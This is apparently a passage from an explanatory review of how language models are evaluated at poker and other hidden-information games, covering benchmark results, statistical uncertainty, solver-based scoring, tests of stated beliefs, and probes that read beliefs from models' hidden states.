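A player who folds every hand loses 64.6 big blinds per 100 hands (bb/100), rather than the full 75 posted in blinds, because the opposing program sometimes folds first. GPT-4 lost more than twice as much, so it would have done much better by always folding. Grok 4 and GPT-4o lost about as much as they would have by always folding, so the chips they put in voluntarily earned them roughly nothing. GPT-5.3 lost a quarter as much as a player who always folds.

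### Which differences are real?

Provost and colleagues define the ± in their main results as the standard deviation of the match, which here means the standard error of the average. In fact, the column mixes two measures. Their detailed results show that the figures for the GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 models are one standard error, while the rest are about 1.96 times that, the half-width of a 95% interval. Claude Opus 4.6's ±8.6 therefore looks almost three times as uncertain as GPT-5.3's ±3, when the standard errors are 4.4 and 3.0. (GPT-4o's score also differs between the two sets of results, at −64.9 in one and −60.9 in the other.)

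The combined standard error for two models is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. GPT-5.3 leads Claude Opus 4.6 by 4.3 bb/100 with a combined standard error of 5.3, so the data don't show which is better. The same is true of every pair among the top six models in the table. GPT-5.5 may be better than GPT-5.3, but its lead of 2.8 bb/100 has a combined standard error of 3.9, which is too large to tell. GPT-5.3's lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro is 3.9 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

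Extended reasoning clearly helped GPT-5.4, which did 39.7 bb/100 better at its highest reasoning setting than with no reasoning, a gap of about five standard errors. This counts against a suggestion by Li and colleagues, who noticed that scores don't rise steadily from older to newer models and wondered whether deeper reasoning makes it harder for a model to decide which poker principle applies. The dip they point to within OpenAI's models, from GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.4, is also well within the noise.

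Provost and colleagues emphasise that every model plays far below their program, GTO Wizard AI, but the best models of spring 2026 did about as well against it as Slumbot, a former champion built only for poker. The models lost about 16 bb/100 and Slumbot lost 19.4 bb/100. The comparison is indirect, because Slumbot never played these models and GTO Wizard AI may have changed since it played Slumbot in 2022. No humans took part, and a professional's usual win rate of 5 bb/100 is against other people. Even the four specialists who played the program Libratus in 2017 lost to it by 14.7 bb/100.

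### Newer models

There seem to be no published scores against GTO Wizard AI for GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4 models. In June 2026, GTO Wizard's *AI Poker Leaderboard* stated that no major language model had won, but its table was empty.

The latest results for the two-player game are ratings from matches between models. In November 2026, Plomecka and colleagues rated Claude Fable 5.1 at 379 and Gemini 3.7 Flash at 377, too close to tell which plays better, although Claude Fable 5.1 cost 26 cents a turn and Gemini 3.7 Flash 1.4 cents. These ratings don't show how a model would score against an equilibrium player, because beating other models and avoiding losses to an equilibrium player are different skills.

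Grok 4 is the clearest example of a model whose ranking depends on its opponents. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) had ten models from early 2026 play each other for 180,000 hands apiece. GPT-5.2 came first, winning 46.6 big blinds per 100 hands (bb/100). Grok 4 came third with 27.1, while Gemini 3 Pro lost 15.2. But against GTO Wizard AI, Gemini 3 Pro did better than Grok 4 by 30 bb/100, or about 3.5 standard errors.

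Much of Grok 4's profit probably came from weak opponents. It won 90% of its matches against GPT-5 mini, which lost 94.9 bb/100 overall, but Grok 4 had a winning record in only three of its nine pairings. When the other player opened with a raise, Grok 4 reraised 57% of the time, compared with 35% for GPT-5.2, the next most aggressive. Reraising this often can win a lot from opponents who respond badly, but it loses a lot to one who responds well. Differences in the settings may also explain some of the reversal. In Game Arena the stacks were half as deep, the software revealed both players' cards after every hand, and models could read the earlier hands of a 100-hand session and adapt.

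### Misread cards and bad decisions

Some of the models' mistakes have nothing to do with planning. In about 2% of hands, GPT-5.3 was wrong about whether its two cards were of the same suit. Suits matter because five cards of one suit make a flush, one of the stronger hands. In one case, the model held the queen of diamonds and the nine of spades but described them as "Q9s", poker shorthand for a queen and nine of the same suit. It then correctly calculated that it needed about a 28% chance of winning to justify a call, since it had to add 1.25 big blinds to a pot that would then hold 4.5.

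The notation may partly explain the error. The software writes that hand as "Qd9s", where the *s* stands for spades, but in poker shorthand a final *s* means "suited". Provost and colleagues give five examples of this kind of error, from GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.5, and in all five the second card is a spade. If the card's suit had no effect on the error, all five would be spades only about once in a thousand times. Writing the cards out in words would easily test this, but Provost and colleagues don't report trying it.

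These misreadings can't explain much of GPT-5.3's loss. For 2% of hands to account for all 16 bb/100, each would have to lose eight big blinds on average, and mistaking the suits usually changes a hand's chance of winning by only a few percentage points. Models also make worse errors, but nobody has reported how often. Gemini 3 Pro described a board that had two queens of spades, and Li and colleagues cite a hand in which Claude Opus 4.6 mistook three fours for a king and a queen with no pair. There may be other misreadings, since they show up only if the model mentions them in its short explanation.

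Provost and colleagues also found strategic errors. When GPT-5.3 was in the big blind, it responded to the program's raises by re-raising with only its very best hands and calling with almost everything else. Poker players call this an unbalanced range, where a range is the set of hands with which a player takes a given action. An opponent who noticed could fold to GPT-5.3's re-raises, knowing they meant a very strong hand. The models also varied their actions much less than the program did, usually doing the same thing every time they held a particular hand.

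The evidence from full-scale poker that models rarely randomise is suggestive but coarse. In 2,500 hands as the small blind, a model gets any particular suited hand, such as ace-six, only seven or eight times. A model that raised with that hand 90% of the time would often appear to raise every time. Shadarevian and colleagues provide better evidence by prompting models repeatedly in small games.

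Neither habit necessarily loses chips in this benchmark, because GTO Wizard AI doesn't adapt to its opponent and so doesn't exploit frequency mistakes. The loss of 16 bb/100 has to come mainly from value mistakes, which are actions an equilibrium player would never take. Provost and colleagues don't show where in the hand these mistakes happen. Their charts of the models' ranges cover only the first decisions, before the flop, which a model could most easily have learned from published charts.

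They also conclude that the models don't seem to consider the range of cards each player might hold. That may be true, but the evidence is weak because a model asked for a one- or two-sentence explanation has little room to mention ranges, even if it considered them in its longer hidden reasoning.

A model's poker score alone doesn't show how well it plans. If a model calls a large bet on the river and loses more than it should, it may have misread the board, misjudged what the opponent was likely to hold, or made an arithmetic mistake. It may also have planned badly two rounds earlier by making the pot too large. The score is the same in each case. A good score is also ambiguous, because the model may have been following remembered advice rather than planning.

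### Why do models lose here but not in small games?

GPT-5.3 loses 0.16 big blinds per hand in hold'em, whereas frontier models from the same period broke even against equilibrium strategies in Shadarevian and colleagues' generated card games. Part of this difference may be due to imprecise measurement, because the margin of error in the generated games allowed for a loss of up to 0.24 chips per deal. If a chip is roughly comparable to a big blind, the models could have been losing at the same rate as GPT-5.3 without the test detecting it.

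If the difference is real, hold'em differs from those games in several ways at once:

| Possible reason | Evidence so far | Tested separately? |
|---|---|---|
| The game's size leaves more situations that familiar advice doesn't cover | Models differ more in the more demanding generated games | No |
| Models lose track of the cards or the betting | GPT-5.3 misread its suits in about 2% of hands | Partly: there is a count, but no measured cost |
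| Models choose poor bet sizes | Hold'em allows thousands of sizes, while players in one generated game had only ten chips | No |
| Mistakes build up over four rounds of betting | Models with similar play before the flop get very different results | No |

The last row comes from Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 mini both raised more than 90% of hands from the small blind, yet their results differed by 141 bb/100. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues suggest that decisions after the flop may account for much of the gap. This is plausible, but the models also played differently before the flop. GPT-5 mini folded its big blind to a raise 21% of the time, compared with 8% for GPT-5.2.

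Li and colleagues propose another explanation, which they call the decision-binding problem. A model may know all the relevant principles and still apply the wrong one, for example by following general advice about the shared cards when the opponent's betting should have mattered more. Their scaffold improved results, but it interprets the cards for the model, supplies expert advice and limits the choice of actions all at once, so it is unclear which of these problems was holding the models back.

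Simpler experiments could separate the explanations. An evaluator could limit both players to three bet sizes, or have the software state what hand the model currently holds. The evaluator could also start each hand on the river, the last betting round, with the pot and both players' ranges given. If models still lost heavily there, looking too few rounds ahead could not be the main reason.

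## How can each decision be scored instead of the final result?

GPT-5.3's loss of 16 big blinds per 100 hands at hold'em doesn't show which of its decisions lost the chips. An evaluator can use a solver to grade each decision separately, which also removes most of the luck from the score.

### Answer keys for poker hands

*PokerBench* (Zhuang, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) uses solvers to label 11,000 situations from six-player no-limit hold'em with one correct action each. It includes only situations where the solver's strategy takes one action more than half the time. The set is balanced so that folding, calling, checking and betting are each correct equally often. Without this balancing, a player who always folds would score close to 90%. GPT-4 chose the right action in 65.5% of the situations, and the right action with the right bet size in 53.6%.

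A single label per situation discards much of the solver's output. If the solver calls 60% of the time and folds 40%, the two actions have the same expected value, but the answer key marks every fold as wrong. It also penalizes a fold with no loss in expected value as heavily as one that gives up a large pot.

Zhuang and colleagues then trained a small model, Llama-3-8B, on similar labelled situations, and its exact-match score rose to 78.3%. Versions of this model with higher scores beat versions with lower ones over 50,000 hands, which suggests that the score measures something useful. But the best version lost to GPT-4 by 22.2 bb/100. Zhuang and colleagues partly attribute the loss to a type of bet that hardly appeared in the training data because equilibrium players rarely make it. GPT-4 made this bet in 15 hands and won all of them. This explanation is plausible, but the loss may be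 due to chance. The match lasted only 1,000 hands, and with a standard deviation of 13 big blinds per hand, the standard error is about 41 bb/100, which is larger than the loss.

Wang, Beardsell and colleagues (2026), in *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies*, ask a model for the probability of each action and compare these probabilities with the solver's, which avoids scoring against a single label. Across eight model setups, supplying rules extracted from solver data roughly halved the distance between the two sets of probabilities and raised agreement on the most likely action from 57.2% to 76.1%. This is a fairer way to grade mixed strategies, but the distance doesn't measure chips lost, and neither test measures what the model thinks the opponent holds.

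### Asking for the belief as well

In November 2026, Kingston and colleagues published a test that scores both the action and the belief. They used three open models with 12 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), Qwen2.5-14B, OLMo-2-13B and Mistral-Nemo, none of which is a reasoning model. The models played five two-player games:

- **Kuhn poker**, the three-card game.
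- **Leduc poker**, with six cards in three ranks. Each player gets one private card, and a shared card appears between two rounds of betting. A private card that matches the shared card wins; otherwise the higher card does.
- **Goofspiel**, where each player has four numbered cards and secretly bids one of them for each prize.
- **Liar's Dice**, where each player rolls one die out of sight. They take turns making higher and higher claims about the two dice until someone challenges.
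- **Dark Hex**, on a board of two by two cells. Each player tries to connect two opposite sides without seeing the other's stones, and finds a hidden stone by trying to play on its cell.

The largest of these, Liar's Dice, has 24,576 information sets, so CFR+ can solve them all almost exactly. Each model faced four opponents: one that always bets, one that learned by playing against itself, one that plays the equilibrium, and one that works out a belief and plays a best response to it. (In Goofspiel and Dark Hex, this last opponent just used a fallback strategy.)

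At each decision, the software asked the model for an action. It then asked, in a separate call, for the probability of each possible hidden state. The second call described the same situation but didn't include the chosen action. Kingston and colleagues compared the stated belief with the equilibrium posterior using the total variation distance:

$$\text{TVD}(p,q)=\frac12\sum_x|p(x)-q(x)|$$

Total variation distance measures how much probability would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no possibility in common. Another common measure, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, can become infinite when a model assigns zero probability to a card the opponent could hold, so a single answer could make the average infinite.

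The full test covers eight properties:

| Property | What the test measures |
|---|---|
| Invariance | How much the model's play changes when the actions get new names. It shouldn't change at all. |
| Adaptivity | Whether the model gets closer to a best response as it plays more hands against the same opponent. |
| Randomisation | Regret, compared with that of a player who moves at random. Despite the name, it doesn't measure how often the model varies its actions. |
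| Payoff sensitivity | How much play changes when every payoff is rescaled in the same way. |
| Calibration | The error in the stated probabilities, compared with that of a player who always gives every possibility the same probability. |
| Sequential rationality | How far play is from the reference strategy in situations that an equilibrium player would almost never reach. Scripted opening moves take the model there. |
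| Belief error and belief-action consistency | The distance from the stated belief to the equilibrium posterior, and how often the action is a best response to the stated belief. |
| Value of information | How often the model makes a move that reveals something worth knowing. Only Dark Hex allows this test. |

### Three scores for one hand

The earlier hand of Kuhn poker shows why belief error, consistency and regret need separate scores. Player 1 holds the Q and has checked, and player 2 has bet. If player 2 holds the J with probability *q*, calling is worth 3*q* − (1 − *q*) = 4*q* − 1 chips more than folding. In equilibrium, the posterior probability of the J is 1/4, so calling and folding are worth the same.

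Suppose a model gives the J and the K equal probability. Its stated belief differs from the equilibrium posterior by 0.25. Calling is worth one chip more than folding under that belief, so folding would be inconsistent with it. But folding has zero regret against an equilibrium opponent.

| Stated probability of the J | Action | Belief error | Consistent with the belief? | Regret against an equilibrium opponent | Regret against one who always bets |
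|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | Fold | 0.25 | No | 0 | 1 |
| 1/2 | Call | 0.25 | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | Fold | 0.25 | Yes | 0 | 1 |
| 1/4 | Fold | 0 | Yes | 0 | 1 |
| 1/4 | Call | 0 | Yes | 0 | 0 |

The last column uses one of the test's four opponents, one who always bets. This opponent is as likely to hold the J as the K, so the 50/50 belief is right, although the test scores it as an error. A model that gives the equilibrium answer and folds gets perfect marks in the three middle columns but loses a chip on average against this opponent.

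A yes-or-no measure of consistency is also harsh. A model that gives the J a probability of 0.26 and folds counts as inconsistent, though by its own estimate folding is only 0.04 chips worse than calling. Such near misses can be common, because an equilibrium player mixes between actions only when their values are equal.

A graded measure would treat small and large contradictions differently. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measure how much expected value an action loses compared with the best single action under the model's belief. They separate this loss from the value of knowing the hidden fact. In the first row of the table, folding loses 1.5 chips on average compared with a player who can see the card. One chip of that loss comes from contradicting the belief, and half a chip comes from not seeing the card. Okcu and colleagues applied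 the measure to a model in a fully visible maze, so their results provide little evidence about card games.

Kingston and colleagues checked whether near-ties explained their low consistency scores. They counted actions within 0.01 of the best as equally good, which raised Qwen's agreement in Kuhn poker from 63% to 78%. But this also raised random play's agreement from 50% to 65%, so Qwen's margin over chance didn't change.

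### What the three models did

| | Qwen | OLMo | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from stated belief to equilibrium posterior | 0.250 | 0.283 | 0.288 |
| The same, after the first decision of a hand | 0.420 | 0.423 | 0.428 |
| A player who never updates, after the first decision | 0.491 | 0.419 | 0.417 |
| Consistency above chance, where actions mostly varied | 0.19 | −0.04 | 0.17 |
| Game-opponent pairings with more regret than random play | 1 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |

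These results are for models without memory of earlier hands. Over all decisions, the models' stated beliefs were only somewhat closer to the posterior than a baseline that gives every possibility the same probability, which would be 0.34 to 0.35 away. That baseline is easy to beat in Kuhn poker because it seems to give a third of the probability to the card in the player's own hand. Its distance from the posterior reaches 0.67, and spreading probability evenly over the other two cards can't produce a distance above 0.5.

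Across all decisions, a player who never updated would be 0.17 to 0.18 from the posterior, closer than any of the models. This baseline has an unfair advantage because it starts each hand with the correct equilibrium posterior, which for the player who moves second already includes what the opponent's first action revealed. The later decisions are a better comparison, and there the models did about as well as the baseline, with Qwen slightly ahead.

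Belief-action consistency also needs a baseline, because a random action can happen to be a best response to the model's beliefs. This occurs half the time in Kuhn poker and 12% of the time in Liar's Dice. In pairings of a game and an opponent where the models' actions mostly varied with the situation, Qwen and Mistral scored modestly above chance and OLMo slightly below. The Mistral and OLMo figures each come from only four pairings. OLMo's actions agreed with its beliefs more often than chance in Leduc poker but less often in Goofspiel and Liar's Dice.

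The models' actions often didn't depend on the situation. In 14 of the 60 combinations of model, game and opponent, the model never faced two different situations from the same seat with the same legal actions. In another 8, it did, but the reference player's most likely action didn't vary between them. In the remaining 38, the model's action never varied in 10, sometimes varied in 20, and always varied in 8.

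A regret score can be misleading on its own. In Kuhn poker, OLMo did the same thing in each seat whatever card it held, yet 83% of its decisions were within 0.01 chips of the best, the highest share of the three models. Many decisions in Kuhn poker are hard to get wrong. Under Kuhn's payoffs, a player who always checks and folds makes a zero-regret choice at 84% of decisions against an equilibrium opponent who never opens the betting.

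Renaming the actions shifted up to 0.21 of Qwen's probability in games other than Dark Hex, and up to 0.38 of OLMo's. Reversing the order of the options in the prompt changed 19% to 27% of decisions. Rescaling the payoffs in Kuhn poker had no effect on OLMo, but its choices in that game did not depend on its card either.

### When to withhold a score

A model that always does the same thing can agree with its stated belief by coincidence. Kingston and colleagues therefore withhold a belief score, and give the reason, if:

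- there are fewer than 30 usable answers, or the scorer can't match them to the equilibrium posterior;
- the model never saw two different situations from the same seat, or saw too few different hands;
- the equilibrium posterior changed, but the model gave the same action and the same belief every time.

The rule withheld 57 of the 180 belief scores, all in Goofspiel and Dark Hex. These games have no chance events, so a model without memory can play the same hand thousands of times against a predictable opponent. For each of the three belief measures, 14 combinations had too little variety to score and 5 failed the third test. Those 5 failures tell us about the models, which faced different situations but didn't respond to the differences.

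The third test is lenient because it excludes scores only when both the action and the stated belief stay the same. Mistral never varied its action in Leduc poker, but its stated beliefs changed, so its scores counted. The separate consistency figures for combinations where actions mostly varied are therefore more informative than the overall averages.

The rule applies only to belief scores, but Qwen's value-of-information result shows that other scores need a similar check. Without memory, Qwen scored a perfect 1.00 in Dark Hex, but it was repeating one pattern of play. Once it had a transcript of recent hands and its actions varied, it scored 0.39, about the same as random play.

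### Memory and temperature

Kingston and colleagues repeated the experiment with memory, using either a short running summary or a summary plus a transcript of recent hands. Memory made actions less constant in 9 of the 13 combinations of model and game where they could test this. With the transcript, for example, the share of Mistral's decisions in Leduc poker that followed a constant pattern fell from 100% to 17%.

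This doesn't show that the models used the history well, because their beliefs moved further from the equilibrium posterior, from 0.25 to 0.30 for Qwen and by slightly more for the other two. The longer prompt may only have disrupted a fixed response, and Kingston and colleagues didn't run a control with a prompt of the same length but no history.

The test for adaptivity couldn't settle the question either, because it compares the first thousand hands with the second thousand. Kingston and colleagues wrote a program that does adapt. In Kuhn poker against the opponent who always bets, it won 0.14 chips per hand in the first hundred hands and 0.34 afterwards. But its adaptivity score was close to zero, because it did most of its learning early in the first thousand hands.

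Temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, had a large effect on how many actions were constant. The main runs used a temperature of 0, at which a model always gives its most likely reply. A model that would bet 60% of the time with a J and 90% with a K therefore bets every time with both. At a temperature of 0.2, the action never varied in 5 of 50 combinations, down from 16 of 46, counting those where the reference doesn't vary either. Part of this drop is probably mechanical, since a single random choice can break a constant pattern. An earlier version of the prompt also gave very different results for OLMo and Mistral in Kuhn poker.

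The beliefs were much more stable. At the higher temperature, their distance from the posterior was 0.252 to 0.298, almost the same as before. The evidence that these models state poor beliefs is therefore stronger than the evidence that they ignore the situation.

### Does the stated belief matter to the action?

In Kingston and colleagues' test, the belief prompt tells the model to assume that the opponent can't be exploited, but the action prompt doesn't. A model might sensibly call because it treats the opponent as weak, then give a belief that favours folding when told to assume a strong one. The test would mark this as inconsistent. The belief prompt also gives three steps for updating the probabilities, so the score partly measures how well a model follows instructions. Sobotka and colleagues found that a model's internal beliefs can be more accurate than those it states.

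Another approach is to ask the model for its move and its beliefs together. Joshi (2026), in *Confident at the moment of action*, did this in a chess variant where players can secretly move royal status from one piece to another, and capturing the royal piece wins. Each turn, the model gave a move and its probabilities for which enemy piece was royal. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite captured 62 pieces that it had given at least a 50% chance of being royal, and only one of them was.

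The model was clearly overconfident, but its low hit rate doesn't show that it missed available evidence. No predictor Joshi tried, including a purpose-built tracking program, reliably did better than giving every enemy piece the same probability. In small card games, by contrast, the equilibrium posterior shows how much a player could have inferred. Asking for a belief along with a move may also change the move.

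Evaluators can also take the belief from the model's written reasoning. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* had a language model rate, from 0 to 2, how well actions matched the reasoning behind them. Average scores ranged from 1.53 for a 3-billion-parameter model to 1.88 for OpenAI's o4-mini. These scores look far better than the results above, but this kind of judge rates only whether the action fits the explanation, not whether it is a best response to any particular belief.

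In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, Zhang and Sarkar (2026) do compute the best response and test newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek v4 Pro. In one of their games, two players each request an amount from 50 to 70 and earn a bonus for asking slightly less than the other. The prompt described how many steps ahead the opponent reasons. Each model's move almost always matched the action it expected from its opponent, even when that expectation was wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.6's errors, for example, came from reasoning through too few steps.

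Small models' problems therefore may not carry over to stronger ones. However, these games only require a model to predict one action by the opponent and make a simple calculation to find the best response. Acting on a probability distribution over hidden cards is harder. Even in the simpler games, models' moves sometimes didn't match their beliefs when they had to infer the opponent's level of reasoning from 30 past moves. Against the most sophisticated opponent, they identified the level almost perfectly, but in 64 of 80 trials they played the move of someone who doesn't think about the opponent at all.

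### What would a frontier model have to show?

Kingston and colleagues make no claims about larger models, but they are now running the test on instruction-following and reasoning models with around 30 billion parameters. Frontier models have regret scores but no comparable test of their stated beliefs. In Shadarevian and colleagues' generated games, 98% of frontier models' decisions had zero regret in the easiest third, falling to 93% in the hardest games the researchers could score.

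A convincing experiment would need to describe the opponent the same way in both prompts and vary the order of the two questions. At decisions where the opponent has revealed something, the model's beliefs should be clearly better than those of a player who never updates. Its actions should follow those beliefs when the alternatives differ meaningfully, and the results should hold across several prompts and temperatures. If a game has several equilibria, the evaluator should either accept any belief that one of them supports or specify the opponent's strategy so that only one belief is correct.

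Specifying player 2's strategy also makes it easy to test whether a model's belief changes when it should. The prompt could include how often player 2 bluffs with the J. A model that holds the Q and faces a bet should then call if player 2 bluffs often and fold if bluffs are rare.

Player 1's opening move with the K is a better test of planning than a call or fold, which can't test it because no decision follows. Suppose player 2 calls an opening bet a third of the time with the Q and never with the J. Betting the K is then worth 7/6 of a chip. If player 2 never bluffs after a check, checking is worth only 1 chip, so the model should bet. If player 2 always bluffs with the J, checking and then calling is worth 3/2, so the model should check. The two cases differ only in what player 2 does after a check, and a model that always bets the K gets the second one wrong.

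## Do models fail to infer what is hidden, or fail to act on it?

A model that calls when it should fold may have misjudged the opponent's card, or judged it well and still chosen badly. Comparing its stated belief with its move doesn't show which happened, because the stated belief may differ from the information that shaped the move. Sobotka and colleagues examined the internals of three open models, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, as they chose moves in games with hidden information. They conclude that the models have trouble both inferring what is hidden and acting on it.

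The experiments used three kinds of game. In the repeated matrix games, the model and an opponent each choose A or B at the same time, and the prompt lists the payoffs. The opponent plays A with a fixed probability, which the model has to estimate from up to 30 earlier rounds. In a version of Kuhn poker enlarged to twenty cards, three copies of a model bet for up to three rounds. In The Chameleon, a party game, four players see the same 16 words. Three of them know which word is secret, and the fourth, the chameleon, has to bluff. Each player gives a one-word clue, and then they vote on who the chameleon is.

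### Reading a belief out of a model

As a language model processes text, each layer turns every token into a list of several thousand numbers, called a hidden state. A linear probe estimates a fact about the game from these numbers by giving each one a weight and adding them up. For a hidden state *h*, the estimated probabilities are

$$\hat b=\text{softmax}(Wh+c)$$

where softmax turns a set of scores into probabilities. Training finds the weights *W* and offsets *c* that best predict the true answer, which the researchers know because they set up the game. The language model itself doesn't change. Sobotka and colleagues read the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, just before the model names its move, and tested each probe on games it hadn't trained on.

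The probes are deliberately simple because a more powerful one might work out the answer itself instead of reading what the model had worked out. Linear probes also suit the purpose because expected payoffs, such as the value of calling with the Q in three-card Kuhn poker, are weighted sums of probabilities. *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025), which studies a model trained on poker games, makes the same argument for predictions in general.

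Even a linear probe may do some of the inference. As a control for Llama in the matrix games, Sobotka and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on the raw record of the game (the payoffs, past moves and round number). The probe on Llama's hidden states did well above chance at finding the game's equilibrium and at telling which of two types of opponent the model faced, while the control did no better than chance at either. But the control nearly matched the hidden-state probe at estimating how often the opponent plays A, which takes little more than counting.

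A probe can extract more from a hidden state than from the raw record even if the network has learned nothing useful, because the hidden state combines its inputs in complicated ways. A copy of the network with random weights would be a better control than the raw record.

### Better beliefs inside than in the answers

Sobotka and colleagues also asked the models directly about the hidden facts. The probes were more accurate than the models' answers in four of five tests: the opponent's strategy, the equilibrium, the opponent's card and the chameleon's identity. The exception was the secret word, where they used a cruder method instead of a trained probe.

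This comparison favours the probe. In poker, the probe learned from 1,300 hands labelled with the opponents' cards, while the model had seen none of them. If copies of Llama rarely bluff, the probe can learn that a large bet from one of them means a high card, which Llama has no way to learn. Part of the gap may therefore come from what the probe learned about the opponents. Showing the model some earlier hands with the cards revealed would make the comparison fairer.

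The beliefs became less accurate when the models had to combine several inferences. In one experiment, the prompt described two types of opponent and the model had to work out which it was facing. When each type had a single stated probability of playing A, the probes on the larger models were right more than 75% of the time. When each type had one probability for red rounds and another for blue rounds, accuracy fell below 65%, where chance is 50%. It stayed low or fell further when the prompt gave only each type's payoffs and the model had to derive the equilibrium strategies. A more powerful probe showed the same decline, so the decline isn't mainly due to the original probes being linear.

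Oddly, the larger models' moves were best in that last version, where Llama chose a best response 94% of the time. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that the extra information in the other versions may have misled the models. A simpler explanation may be that the model's two actions have the same expected payoff, as calling and folding the Q do in Kuhn poker. This is true in their example prompt, where both types of opponent have an equilibrium strategy that mixes A and B, so a high score there would mean little.

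### Updating a belief round by round

*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) introduced the Bayesian coherence coefficient, which measures whether a model changes its beliefs by the right amount. The coefficient uses log odds, the logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities, because Bayes' rule then becomes addition.

Suppose that type 1 plays A with probability 0.28 and type 2 with probability 0.63, as in one of Sobotka and colleagues' prompts. A player who considers both types equally likely starts with log odds of ln(0.5/0.5) = 0. If the opponent plays A, the log odds in favour of type 2 should rise by

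$$\ln\frac{0.63}{0.28}=\ln 2.25\approx 0.81$$

After the first A, the odds should be 2.25 to 1, a probability of 69%. If the opponent then plays B, the log odds should change by ln(0.37/0.72) ≈ −0.67, lowering the probability to 54%. A model that moves only from 50% to 60% after the first A has changed its log odds by ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41, half as much as it should.

In general, for two possibilities *z* and *z′*, the observed update after round *t* and the update that Bayes' rule requires are

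$$\hat\Delta_t=\ln\frac{\hat b_t(z)}{\hat b_t(z')}-\ln\frac{\hat b_{t-1}(z)}{\hat b_{t-1}(z')},\qquad \Lambda_t=\ln\frac{P(o_t\mid z)}{P(o_t\mid z')}$$

where *o*ₜ is what the player has just observed, given everything seen before. The coefficient is the correlation between the two across many games. A model that always updates by half the right amount still has a perfect correlation, so Sobotka and colleagues also report the slope of the relationship, which would be 0.5 in that case. A slope of 1 means updates of the right size.

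Llama's updates in the matrix games were about the right size in early rounds but too small in later ones. For beliefs decoded from inside the models, the coefficient fell to less than half its initial value by round 10 in the matrix games, and by the third turn in poker and The Chameleon. Under Bayes' rule it should not have fallen, because a given move should shift the log odds by the same amount in round 15 as in round 1. Some of the decline may come from probes being less reliable on longer histories, but the models' stated beliefs also got worse.

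### From belief to move

Sobotka and colleagues next calculated what the models would have earned in 1,000 matrix games if they had played the best response to the decoded belief about the opponent's strategy. This would have raised the expected payoff in about 95% of games. Llama's play covered 34.4% of the distance from random to optimal play, and acting on the decoded belief would have covered 96.2% of the remaining distance.

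The 95% figure overstates the problem. A best response puts all its probability on one action, so a model that gives the right action a 90% chance still counts as falling short. Llama can't have preferred the worse action in 95% of games, because it would then have earned less than a random player. The 34.4% figure is more informative, though still a poor result for a choice between two actions.

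It is less clear that Llama did badly because it ignored a belief. The raw-record control could estimate that belief almost as well, so a tally of the opponent's moves could have improved Llama's results by a similar amount. The payoffs are also random, so A is equally likely to be better or worse than B against each of the opponent's two actions. In about half of the games, the same action is therefore better against both, and the belief doesn't matter. In Sobotka and colleagues' example, B yields 9.6 rather than 4.2 if the opponent plays A, and 7.9 rather than 4.4 if the opponent plays B. A model that picks A there has failed to compare the payoffs, whatever it believes about the opponent. Separate results for games where the belief matters and games where it doesn't would show how much of the loss involves beliefs.

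Llama also had a bias towards the letter A. It often gave A a probability above 90% when A was the best response, but gave B a much lower probability when B was the best response. The bias remained when B was listed first, so it depends on the letter rather than its position.

These games don't test planning. The opponent plays A with the same probability whatever the model does, so the best move is the one with the highest expected payoff in the current round. Poker does require lookahead, but Sobotka and colleagues made this payoff comparison only in matrix games.

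### Does the model use what the probe finds?

A probe can find information that the model doesn't use in making its choice. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of information left over from earlier processing. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In some parts of the network, a probe could read the count even though those parts no longer affected the answer. Other parts affected the answer, although a probe could read little from them.

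Activation steering, which changes a model's hidden state while it is running, can test whether the model uses what it has inferred. Sobotka and colleagues added a multiple of the probe's weights to the hidden state, for example to push Llama towards the belief that its opponent held a higher card. They then compared its moves with those it made when the opponent did hold such a card. In the matrix games, steering brought the models' play closer to the target in around 70% of trials, where chance is 50%. For gpt-oss in poker, the figure was about 50%. Steering towards a different secret word in The Chameleon also did no better than chance, but that test used the same crude method that had read the secret word poorly.

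The models may therefore make little use of accurate beliefs, or they may act on beliefs stored in a form that the probe only partly captures. Sobotka and colleagues reply that in both cases the model has accurate information and fails to use it. That fairly describes the lost payoff, but it doesn't show where the failure occurs. Amnesic probing, which *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes, could help locate the failure by deleting the information a probe relies on and checking whether the model's behaviour changes.

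Internal beliefs can drive a network's output. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) replaced a transformer's beliefs about interacting agents with beliefs from a different sequence of events. The transformer's predictions then fitted the new sequence almost as well as its normal predictions fitted the original.

Sobotka and colleagues also wrote the decoded belief into the prompt. This changed the models' moves considerably but didn't reliably raise their payoffs. This result is better evidence of a failure to act than the steering result, because the model no longer has to infer the belief or retrieve it from a hidden state. However, the prompt for the matrix games required a single-letter answer, so the model had to calculate and compare two expected payoffs without writing anything down.

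### When models can reason first

To see whether these problems affect stronger models, Sobotka and colleagues repeated the tests that don't require access to hidden states on three commercial models. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 could reason in writing before answering, and GPT-5.4 mini could not.

| | GPT-5.4 mini, without written reasoning | GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with written reasoning |
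|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of stated beliefs | Similar to the best open model | Much better in almost all tests |
| Separate probabilities for red and blue rounds | Accuracy falls | Accuracy rises |
| Updating over many rounds | Gets worse | Gets worse more slowly |
| Bias towards a letter | Favours B | Mostly gone |
| Payoff lost by not acting on the stated belief | Little with two actions, more with three | Not reported |

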